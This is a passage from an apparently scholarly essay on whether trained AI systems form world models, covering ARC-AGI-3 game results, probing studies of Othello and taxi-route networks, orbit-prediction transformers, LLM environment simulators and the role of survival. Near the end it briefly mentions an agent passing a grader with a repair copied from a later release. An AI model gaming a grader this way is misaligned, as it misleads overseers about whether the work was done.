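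These experiments change the environment's rules, not just the wording, but the change is easy to handle because the instructions state all its consequences. A model told that "a king counts as 13" needs only arithmetic. By contrast, when the web shop's owner bans sales, the agent can't tell from the announcement whether the site will still be slow. It has to know whether sales were causing the problem. The results therefore support the third view's claim that trained models can follow rules they did not practise, but they don't show that these models have the causal knowledge required by the theorem about shifts.

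### Games whose rules nobody states

Chollet (2026) introduced a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. At each step, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and must work out what the cells represent, what the actions do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people who are new to the game, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

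That spring, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reviewed 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* labels one of the common failures "True Local Effect, False World Model". The models identified an action's immediate effect but fitted it into a mistaken account of the game. At that point the games were strong evidence for both the second and fourth views, because they required what Sutton says language models lack, a grasp of what will happen if you do something.

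The results changed within months. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI tripled its scores by changing two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One kept the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other condensed old text instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard set-up so that companies can be compared fairly.

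By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. The best scores of later models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are also above 97%. In the table below, the figures for the standard harness come from ARC Prize and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and the best scores come from ARC Prize and its *Results*.

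| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The large effect of the harness fits the theorem by Yamin and colleagues about agents that don't know which version of an environment they are in. Such an agent has to retain what its earlier actions revealed. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the game again from its notes.

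Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact code of its own. In a separate set-up where it could also run programs, it wrote new ones for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what actually happened. (The next section deals with direct tests of what such models have learned.)

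This is the strongest evidence against the second view. The games change both the environment and the goal, and the model has to learn from the results of its own actions. Its weights stay fixed, so the learning takes place in its notes and reasoning. These systems were trained on more than text, so Sutton may still be right that a system trained on text alone could not do this. The developers have not disclosed what they trained the models on. Some of the games have been public since March, so a company could have trained its models on similar ones. The format would then have been familiar, even though the test levels had unfamiliar rules.

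Success at these games also remains very uneven between models. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of non-interactive puzzles, and at 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%, respectively. DeepSeek trained the original V4.1 Flash on a very large and varied set of agent tasks, so it should have done better if breadth alone were enough. A different harness might raise its score, and a larger model might have learned more from the same tasks. Still, practice with software and office work doesn't automatically prepare a model to explore an environment without being told its rules.

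The games are also simpler than most environments because they are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. Every transition probability P is therefore 0 or 1, so the error limit in Theorem 1 is zero because it contains the factor P(1 − P). An agent that succeeds at such games has to discover which things affect which, but it never has to estimate a probability such as 70%.

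### Why mathematics is a different test

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzling because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Faisal lists more famous results that followed, including OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. These are the clearest cases of success at goals that training did not list, because nobody could have put these proofs in the training data or rewarded a model for finding them before they existed.

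Mathematics, however, is an unusually favourable environment. The goal is exact, the rules of inference never change, the whole state of the work is on the page, and a prover can try again after a failed attempt. Mathematics therefore meets most of the conditions that the theorem about goals places on an environment, and does so better than any software project. But a prover knows from the start what each legal step leads to, and the difficulty is choosing among an enormous number of steps. An observer who applied the theorem to a successful prover would recover the rules of inference, which are already in logic textbooks.

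In July 2026, then, one model could achieve extremely hard goals when it knew the rules but failed at most children's-level puzzles when it didn't. Results from a harness called Schema show how much of that gap came from having to discover the rules. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and then use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without Schema and 95.4% with it, with no change to its weights. Schema reran games with low scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the second figure somewhat. Once the model had written down a game's rules, it could reason about the game much as it reasons about mathematics.

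Faisal reports that the organisers of ARC Prize see a common set of skills behind the proofs and the games: working out a goal, planning, memory and exploration. This supports the third view over a wider range than the experiments on small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) did. It also suggests that those experiments underestimate how far skills carry over in the largest systems. Nobody has published a controlled study of the number of training environments for systems that large, so we don't know how much breadth contributes, as opposed to size or better harnesses.

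ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. If a button in one of these games opens a door, an agent can learn this by pressing it once. But if raising the web shop's delivery charge drives away 30% of customers, an agent would have to observe about 80 customers to estimate that figure to within 10 percentage points, and it couldn't undo their having seen the new charge.

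## What tests find about the world models that trained systems hold

If training gives a language model the competence that the theorems require, its choices should reveal an accurate model of its environment. But most researchers looking for world models have used other tests, which support different conclusions. Suppose someone wants to know whether a software agent has learned that a certain edit to the web shop's delivery rule breaks the invoice page.

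Researchers can examine the network's internal activity, or activations, as in the belief-state experiments. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether the invoice test will fail. If the probe works, the network contains the information, but it may not use it. Researchers can also ask the agent to predict the output of the invoice test. A correct answer shows that the agent can work out the consequence when asked. A wrong answer may only mean that it got the format wrong, and an agent that predicts well may still ignore its predictions when it acts. The method in the proofs is to give the agent a choice between goals and infer probabilities from what it picks. This shows what the agent takes into account when it decides, provided it understands the goals and pursues them competently.

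### Othello boards and New York streets

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, known as Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. A transcript lists only the squares where the players put their pieces, so the network never saw a board or the rules. It still predicted legal moves almost every time, and a probe could read the position of the pieces from its activations. The study became an influential argument that learning to predict sequences can build a model of the world that produced them.

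Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that a network with a very poor world model can pass tests of whether its next move is legal. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a network that always gives each column a probability of one in seven will propose a legal move on more than 99% of boards, even though it encodes nothing about the board. Two boards can allow the same next moves and differ in which moves are legal only many turns later, so a good test has to check longer sequences of moves.

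They applied this idea to taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting intersection, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some noise in the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. In the table below, the third column of figures measures how far the network allows the same directions after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The last column measures how many of the directions that distinguish two different positions the network recognises.

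| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Same position treated alike | Different positions told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with noise | Almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The last column is a somewhat unfair measure of the first two networks. The test requires a network to allow every legal route, but training only on efficient routes should lead a network to give legal detours almost no probability. The poor results in the third column are harder to explain this way, because the best route onward doesn't depend on how the taxi arrived.

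Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain the impossible streets.

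They then forced the networks off their routes by replacing some turns with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's success rate from 99% to 66%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so about a third of trips would have included a detour at that rate (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33), and the network seems to have failed on almost all of those trips. The random-walk network still succeeded on 93% of trips when half of its turns were replaced.

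Tests on Othello gave a similar result. A network trained on championship games often treated identical boards differently and failed immediately when forced to make unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games did well on both tests. Championship games, like the logs of competent engineers, contain few examples of what happens after a mistake.

Varied training data also helped a pretrained language model. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter model to solve planning puzzles, such as building a given stack of blocks. Some versions learned from efficient plans and others from random walks. The researchers stopped each model partway through a plan, added every possible next action in turn, and checked whether the model distinguished valid actions from invalid ones. Models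 whose training data covered more of the possible states generally did better. In some models, a probe could separate valid from invalid actions even though the model's output probabilities could not, so a test of the output alone would have underestimated what the model contained.

### When a poor map counts against a theorem

The taxi results do not contradict the theorem about goals, even though the network finds 97% of shortest routes and its map is nonsense. Reaching a destination is a single sub-goal, and the theorem gives no information at depth 1. The theorem also requires competence at far more goals than the researchers gave the network. A fairer set would include passing the library and then the station, or getting to the station after a wrong turn. The shortest-route network fails at the second kind, so it has both a poor map and narrow competence, as the theorem would lead us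 to expect.

To show that broad competence doesn't require a world model, an agent with a poor map would have to succeed at the goals that depend on the map. If it fails at them, the theorem implies nothing about what it knows.

The random-walk network handles detours well, but its map is still incoherent. A network can have a high average success rate without a fully correct map. If it misrepresented 1% of Manhattan's 9,846 stretches of street, its map would have about 98 mistakes, but nearly all its trips could still go well. The theorem rules out such mistakes only for an agent with a low failure rate on every goal, including the goals that depend on those particular streets.

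### Orbits and forces

A system can also predict well without deeper knowledge. Kepler could predict a planet's position by fitting an ellipse to its orbit, while Newton could explain the orbit by a force that also acts on falling apples and the Moon. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer is more like Kepler or Newton. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

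They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the force on a planet. A network that already represented Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to get the rest right, but this network's predictions were poor. To find out what rule it was following, the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't include distance. When the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that was given the true positions, velocities and masses, it recovered Newton's law every time.

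The same study found that Othello networks often reconstruct "enough of" the board to identify the legal moves, while getting some pieces wrong. Pretraining was still useful. After training to identify which player had more pieces, a transformer pretrained to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the strength at the other 440. Most of the results were poor. These models had surely read Newton's law many times, but the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces. The experiment therefore tests whether a model recognises when its knowledge applies, and is weak evidence of whether it has that knowledge.

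*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to the design of the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. An untrained network treats neighbouring intervals as unrelated, so it has to learn how they are arranged in space before it can compute distances. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from growing.

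With 100 past positions to work from, the new network learned ellipses. Probes recovered the shape of the orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with only about 0.9. When the researchers let it see only the last two positions, the results reversed, and probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999. Over a short time step, the laws of motion give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

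Two positions are too few to identify an ellipse reliably, but they are enough to apply this formula if the network can work out the acceleration, which depends on the force.

The network that learned ellipses also made the more accurate predictions, so training that rewards only prediction did not favor Newton's force law. If a rocket pushed the planet off its orbit, the force law would still hold, but a curve fitted to the old path would be wrong. These data include no interventions on the planets. In this respect, the experiments support the theorem about shifts, since they show that a network can predict excellently under fixed conditions and still lack the knowledge it would need after an intervention.

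### Language models as simulators

A language model can also simulate the environment. The examiner gives it a description of the situation and an action, then compares its prediction with what happens. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way in five text environments and measured how well the same models acted in four of them. The table shows results for simulated household tasks and school science experiments. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the environment's reply exactly.

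| Model | Household: tasks completed | Household: predictions correct with no examples / with three | Science: tasks completed | Science: predictions correct with no examples / with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 45% / 64% | 13% | 41% / 56% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 35% / 67% | 68% | 13% / 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 65% / 77% | 66% | 57% / 73% |

GPT-5 completed about twelve times as many household tasks as GPT-4o-mini but predicted the results of actions less accurately when it had no examples. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a system can act well without a world model. Three examples nearly doubled GPT-5's prediction score on household tasks, and so few examples can't teach much about how a house works, though they can show how the program words its replies. An agent looking for a key in a drawer needs to know that the drawer will open, but not what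 sentence the program will print.

Later studies therefore use other measures. *MemWM* (2026) mainly scores whether the predicted state is right, and treats exact matches and shared words as insufficient. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) counts a prediction as correct if it distinguishes the result of the chosen action from the result of another action on the same web page. This is closer to what an agent needs to choose an action.

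Direct training on prediction works very well in simple environments. Li and colleagues trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on recorded attempts, using 40,000 from each of several environments and 70,000 from a simulated online shop. The model then exactly predicted 99.9% of the replies from the household environment and 98.6% from the science environment, but only 79% from the shop. The researchers also let agents act in the model's simulation of an environment, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. The repeated actions completed 96% as many household tasks as agents did when they worked in the real environment from the start. For the shop the figure was 67%, partly because its search results are so varied.

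Real software is harder to predict. *Qwen-AgentWorld* tested how well models predict the results of 2,170 steps from agents' work with terminals, code, search engines, phones and other systems. Another model compared each prediction with the real output and scored it for accuracy, consistency, format and other qualities. The best overall score was 58.7 out of 100, from a model trained specifically for the task, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. The best score was 68.5 in software engineering and 37.8 in search. The test allows for details that nobody could predict, such as the number a computer assigns to a running program. It scores facts more strictly, and the models were weakest on factual accuracy. A model that knows what a search engine does may still score low on search because it doesn't know what is on the web today.

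Training on terminal sessions alone raised the software engineering score from 52.0 to 63.5 and the search score from 20.2 to 32.0. The Qwen team takes this as evidence of general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and terminal sessions contain little about web search, so it is more likely that the model already had much of the knowledge and learned how to use it for this kind of question.

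Practice at prediction also made models better agents. After the Qwen team trained a model to predict single replies, without using tools, its score on one test of everyday computer work rose by 11.3 points. Predicting consequences and choosing actions therefore seem to draw on some of the same abilities. However, neither this study nor that of Li and colleagues compares a base model with the same model after agentic reinforcement learning. That comparison would matter most for the third view, because it would show whether learning to act improves a model's predictions.

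Some errors come from failing to keep track of earlier changes. If an agent deletes a file, the terminal may print nothing, but an attempt to read the file twenty commands later should produce an error. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, point out that rereading the earlier output won't reveal the deletion, so the simulator has to infer the change when it happens and remember it. They gave a language model a written record of the current state to update after each action, along with notes on how the environment had behaved in the past. Its predictions improved, and more of the actions that agents chose inside the simulation remained valid in the real environment. The model's parameters stayed the same, so a low score from an ordinary prompt can understate what a model can predict.

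### How to question a language model

No published study seems to have run the theorems' procedure on a language model. Richens and colleagues tried it only on agents with a built-in world model, and the experiment with blocks on a table used direct requests for predictions instead.

A first test could use an imaginary machine with five states and three actions. From each state, each action leads to one of three states, with probabilities that the experimenter sets, and every state can be reached from every other. This gives 75 transition probabilities, 45 of them above zero. The states and actions should have invented names, so that the model can't rely on text it was trained on.

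The model then needs a way to learn how the machine behaves. It could read a log, try things out for a few hundred steps, or be trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks such as reaching a given state. The last option comes closest to testing whether normal training produces the knowledge the theorems predict. The experimenter should withhold the probabilities, because otherwise the test would measure only whether the model can do arithmetic.

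Each question would state a diagnostic goal in words, such as: "Either press green and then have at most 60 of 100 pulls of the lever in state Dax end in state Wug, or press red and then have more than 60 end there." Varying the limit from 0 to 99 gives 100 goals for each transition, or 7,500 in all. Since the model's answers may vary, the experimenter might ask each question 20 times and record how often it picks green. That makes 150,000 short answers, which is a lot for a person but practical for a language model. If the model's failure rate were at most 0.05 on every goal, the experimenter could use Cifuentes's theorem, which allows random choices, to determine a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.08.

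The first press is enough to recover the probabilities. To measure the failure rate, the experimenter would have to let the model carry out a sample of the goals to the end, because a model that bets correctly but gives up after 30 pulls has failed. If the model is allowed to write and run programs, the result applies to the model and its tools together, since both contribute to the choice.

As a control to help explain any failure, the experimenter could tell the model the true probabilities and ask the same questions again. If it still chose badly, the problem would be in understanding the goals or calculating the odds. If it now chose well, its earlier mistakes must have come from not knowing how the machine behaves. The experimenter should also report the error separately for the 45 transitions that can occur, to expose a model that always presses green.

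To address the disagreement between the first three views directly, researchers could run the same test on a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model with agentic reinforcement learning, all built from the same pretraining. The base model would need some worked examples to show it the answer format. If a model chose badly, probes could then show whether it still had the probabilities somewhere in its activations. Similarly, some of the planners that Emami and colleagues studied had information about valid actions that their output didn't show.

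### Success without a statement of the rules

A model might succeed in an environment whose rules it can't state, just as people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they balance. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on this. Liu built 56 small worlds with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials and that everything stops if the player presses the second button too late. The layout changes between attempts, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help. A score of 5 means reaching the goal.

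GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 with no information about a world and 4.96 with a note of at most 300 characters stating the rules. When it played eight times with full memory of its earlier attempts, it averaged 4.41 over the last four. Liu compared this with a chain of eight agents, each of which played once and then wrote a 300-character note for the next. The later agents in the chain averaged 3.77, and their notes correctly stated only about half of the facts about each world.

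In the ten worlds where the chain did worst, agents that could read the full record of all earlier attempts averaged 4.29, while agents that relied on a writer's 300-character summary of the same record averaged 3.47. On a set of 12 worlds that included these ten, such summaries stated 47% of the facts. The agents with the full record therefore did better than one would expect from what a writer could put into words.

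This does not show that the agents knew more than they could say. An agent may discover a missing rule while playing, halfway through an attempt. Nobody asked the most successful agents to state the rules, and the writers of the notes had to choose what to include, although Liu's own notes fitted every rule into the same space. Other results suggest that knowledge in words accounts for most of the success. All six models in the study did very well when they had the rules in writing. A new agent with a complete written record generally did about as well as the agent that had played all the earlier attempts, so the record contained most of what the first agent had learned. Liu has so far used a set of 323 multiple-choice questions about the worlds to grade the notes. Asking an agent the same questions straight after a successful attempt would show whether it could state the rules it had just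 used.

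## Whether a wide range of tasks can replace the need to survive

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues explain in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) that a rat in a maze forms a map and can use it to plan routes, rather than just repeating the turns that earned it food. The rat does this without being trained on thousands of tasks. The usual explanation is that animals with a model of their surroundings survive better. Language models don't need to survive, so if that need is what produces world models, training on more tasks may not help language models form them.

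### From staying alive to having a model

The argument from survival owes much to Ashby, whose work led to the idea of a viability boundary, the set of internal limits that an organism can't cross and live. Cold, hunger and predators push the organism towards those limits. It has to counter each disturbance, often before harm is done, so its actions have to fit the disturbance. The conclusion is that the organism must embody a model of those disturbances. Conant and Ashby meant their 1970 theorem to prove this step, but even a constant response counts as a model under the theorem.

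The free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, is a similar claim about anything that persists. According to *Active inference goes to school*, a self-organizing system that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings must, by definition, mostly stay within a limited range of states. For a person, these include a body temperature of about 37°C. In active inference, a theory of behaviour based on this principle, the brain models the causes of its sensations and uses that model to choose actions that keep the body in the expected range.

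This doesn't prove that survival requires a model. The first claim is close to a definition of persisting, and the second assumes the model. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't need this assumption, because it derives the model from competence, which researchers can measure.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the missing step. They treat the agent and its environment as two connected machines that follow fixed rules without randomness. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states, which could be all the states in which an organism is alive. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some set R of combined states that the two machines never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret the agent's internal state x as a belief about the environment's state y:

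belief(x) = all y for which the pair (x, y) is in R.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that the old belief and the reading leave possible.

Suppose the web shop's traffic alternates between quiet and busy hours, and the site goes down if only one server is running in a busy hour. A timer that switches between one server and two, in step with the traffic, keeps the site up. R then pairs one server with quiet traffic and two servers with busy traffic. Under the theorem, an observer can therefore say that the timer "believes" traffic is quiet whenever it runs one server. A controller that always runs two servers also keeps the site up. It has only one internal state, which R pairs with both kinds of traffic, so its "belief" is that traffic is either quiet or busy.

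Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which does its job just by existing and whose beliefs never change. A detective, at the other extreme, rules out suspects as evidence comes in. The theorem covers both, so surviving guarantees a model only in a sense broad enough to include the doorstop's. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent and what its goal is.

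Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects to calling such things models at all. The internal model principle, a later result from control theory, sets a stricter standard than the good regulator theorem, because the controller's state must differ for each state of the disturbance. But a bicycle's suspension spring can meet this standard, because its length depends on the height of the ground under the wheel. (A reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly objects that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything.)

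Thobani proposes that a real model must make predictions about the world that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The theorem about goals comes closer to meeting this standard than the regulator theorems do. It yields numerical estimates of what each action leads to, and an agent that always responded the same way could not achieve the goals the theorem requires. But it meets only half of the standard, because it doesn't show that the agent uses those estimates.

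### What animals have that trained models lack

The more serious case for the need to survive comes from the biology of how animals learn. Pezzulo and colleagues describe current AI training as mostly passive, meaning that someone other than the learner selects the data. Any interactive stage that follows is typically much shorter. The system learns language first and connects other knowledge to it, while people learn in the opposite order. A child has usually handled breakable things before learning the word "fragile", but a robot built on a language model has the word first and must then connect it to objects such as cups.

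An animal also has its own measure of success. Its brain estimates conditions in the body that it can't observe directly, such as a shortage of water, and prepares for needs before they become urgent. Hunger, thirst and pain provide feedback long before anything kills the animal, but a software agent may work for hours before it receives a single reward of +1 or −1.

Animals also choose much of their own experience, and explore more when they can expect to learn something. When an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the command to its sensory systems, which can then cancel out the expected effects and detect what the outside world has caused. The language model that treated its own restart of the server as evidence of a crash similarly failed to distinguish the effects of its own actions from outside events.

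Agentic reinforcement learning reduces some of these differences. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that language models already fitted active inference except that they lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results, and they gave reasons to expect this loop to close soon. An agent that edits code, runs the tests and reads the errors now has such a loop. But its training rewards it for passing the tests and normally doesn't score its predictions of the output, whereas in active inference a brain acts to reduce its prediction errors.

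Developers still choose the tasks, so the training remains partly passive in Pezzulo and colleagues' sense. Pezzulo and colleagues leave open whether the passive approach will run into fundamental limits, and they think active and passive learning might lead to similar representations of some domains, such as space. The networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes show that this can't be assumed, since even the one trained on random walks had an incoherent map. But those networks were trained only on lists of turns, much less than a language model gets from text and practice.

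### One goal or many demands

Survival is a single goal, and a simple reflex can sometimes meet a single goal. Pezzulo and colleagues describe an experiment on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. Researchers held a worm still and recorded 109 of its neurons. The activity kept running through the patterns for seven movements, such as going forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a minimal model that mostly represents the worm's own movements rather than its surroundings.

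A worm needs to survive as much as a rat does, but its model of the environment is less detailed, so the need to survive isn't enough to produce a detailed model. Pezzulo and colleagues attribute the richer models of complex animals to their more complicated bodies and the demands of their ways of life. Comparing worms with rats can't isolate the effect of those demands, because the animals differ in too many other ways.

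The need to survive can even favour ignorance. *Objects of consciousness* argues that natural selection shapes perception to track fitness rather than truth, and gives the example of salt, where both too little and too much can be devastating. Suppose food with 1 or 9 units of salt is bad for an animal and food with 5 units is good. If the animal only has to decide whether to eat, it needs to perceive only "good" or "bad", and measuring the salt is wasted effort.

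But suppose the animal must also respond to a bad meal, by looking for more salt if it has had too little and for water if it has had too much. It now has to tell 1 unit of salt from 9. A wider range of games had the same effect in Wentworth's repaired theorem.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out exactly how much the best policy for a single goal can reveal about the environment. Their environment has n states and m actions, and the agent's reward depends only on the state. A reward for staying alive, for example, would be 1 for every living state and 0 for death. An observer starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities and then learns which policy earns the most reward.

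A policy here assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in some of the states turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties almost never happen. Learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities to a share of 1/mⁿ, which is worth

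log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

Suppose the web shop's site is either up or down, the agent can restart the server or wait, and the reward is 1 whenever the site is up. There are four policies, so learning which one is best gives an observer two bits of information. If the best policy is to restart when the site is down and wait when it is up, the observer learns that restarting is more likely than waiting to bring the site back, and that waiting is more likely than restarting to keep it up, but doesn't learn the probabilities.

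With 20 states and 5 actions, the best policy gives an observer about 46 bits of information. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 19, since each set of 20 must add up to 1). Spreading the 46 bits evenly over these probabilities would narrow the possible range of each by less than 2%. Narrowing each range to a tenth of its original width would take about 6,300 bits, so the observer would need the best policies for at least 136 different rewards.

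Even the 46 bits measure what an observer can infer, not what the agent stores. If pressing the same button in every state is best, knowing this rules out every environment where something else would be better, so the observer still gains 46 bits although the agent is only a reflex. The result also assumes an agent that acts perfectly, never acts at random, has no memory and sees the whole state. Within those limits, it strongly supports the view that one goal reveals little about an environment, even when much depends on that goal.

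Someone who thinks the need to survive is essential can reply that survival itself involves many tasks. An animal may be hungry in the morning, thirsty at noon and hunted in the evening, and each situation calls for different decisions in the same place. Pezzulo and colleagues add that organisms rarely face exactly the same problem twice, and that social life keeps creating new ones. This is a good reply, and it probably explains why rats have mental maps. But it means that survival produces world models because it involves varied tasks, and developers hope to provide that variety by other means.

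### What the risk of death adds

Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent might have to solve the tasks in their proof without repeated attempts, "perhaps due to risk of death". It would then have to keep its failure rate within the proof's limit, and so would need a world model. Other researchers have traced abilities like planning and social understanding to particular pressures, such as uncertain food supplies or life in complex groups. Richens and colleagues think simple either-or navigation tasks could explain these abilities without such pressures, provided that the animal had to succeed the first time.

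In this argument, the risk of death makes each failure matter, but the variety still comes from the tasks. An animal whose survival depended on the same simple choice every day would only need to know how to make that choice.

Death is certainly an effective filter. Suppose half of a population fails 10% of its tests and the other half fails 1%, and any failure is fatal. After 100 tests, about 37% of the more reliable half is still alive, compared with 0.003% of the other half. (The theorem itself assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and nothing leads back from death. The suggestion therefore works only if we treat death as what happens to an agent that fails, and not as one of the states in its environment.)

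Reinforcement learning filters behaviour in a similar way. After a failed attempt, the model's weights remain and improve. Evolution also works over many attempts, since a species continues after one rat dies. Some of what a species has gained this way is present in each animal before it learns anything. Pezzulo and colleagues report that activity in the brain's navigation system can appear before an animal has any experience of navigating.

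The theorem's failure rate measures how often an agent fails but not how serious the failures are. If two agents succeed equally often at every goal, the theorem gives the same guarantee for both, even if failure would kill only one of them.

Nayebi gives another reason to think that a range of tasks can partly replace the need to survive. Suppose an agent looks after the web shop both in normal weeks and during fraud attacks, when it should treat the same order with more suspicion. If its tests mix the two situations, it can do well only by keeping track of which one it is in. Nayebi compares the persistent internal variables that track the situation to basic functions of emotion. Fear may do something similar for an animal by changing many of its decisions at once. Pezzulo and colleagues link emotions to the regulation of the body, whereas Nayebi derives these variables from a mixture of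 tasks alone. The similarity is only in what the variables do, so it doesn't imply that such an agent feels anything.

An experiment could separate the effects of variety and mortality. Researchers could train four groups of small networks in the same 20-state environment, two with a single goal and two with hundreds. In one group of each pair, they would adjust a network's weights after a failure, as usual. In the other group, they would delete the network and replace it with a slightly altered copy of a survivor. Once all four groups had reached a similar success rate, they could use probes to look for the environment's transition probabilities in the networks' activations. If variety is what matters, both groups with many goals should have more accurate models of the environment.

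### What survival tests and training leaves out

Nayebi warns that an agent need not draw a distinction its goals never test. This applies to survival as well as to training, but the two leave different distinctions untested. A danger can kill an animal even if nobody anticipated it, whereas a training suite contains only tasks that developers thought of and could score.

Survival also keeps testing an animal in the place where it lives, and the test changes when the environment does. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Suppose a model answers customers for a shop, and it keeps promising same-day refunds after the shop's new payment company starts delaying them. Customers complain, but their complaints alone don't change the weights. The model can read the complaints and make a note, which may be enough for that customer or project. For a lasting correction, developers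 have to turn such failures into new training tasks.

Survival is also an incomplete test, because evolution has tested each species only in the conditions its ancestors met. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by heading for the brightest part of the horizon, so artificial lights near a beach can lead them inland. They rely on a shortcut that worked for millions of years, much as a software agent may learn one that works only in its training environments.

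The finality of death matters most when dangers are rare. Suppose one task in a thousand contains a trap. A model that always falls into it loses only 0.1% of its average reward, so training puts little pressure on it to learn about the trap. An animal that dies in the first trap it meets has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 such tasks. Under Theorem 1, an agent can be ignorant of rare events, and the need to survive can remove some of that ignorance if the events are fatal and avoidable. Developers can imitate this with large penalties for disasters, or with long tasks where one mistake fails the whole attempt.

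Survival is also harder to cheat. A grader may accept a repair that the agent copied from a later release, but an animal that eats something with no nourishment gets hungry again. A sweet taste can still mislead the animal for a while, even if the food contains no sugar.

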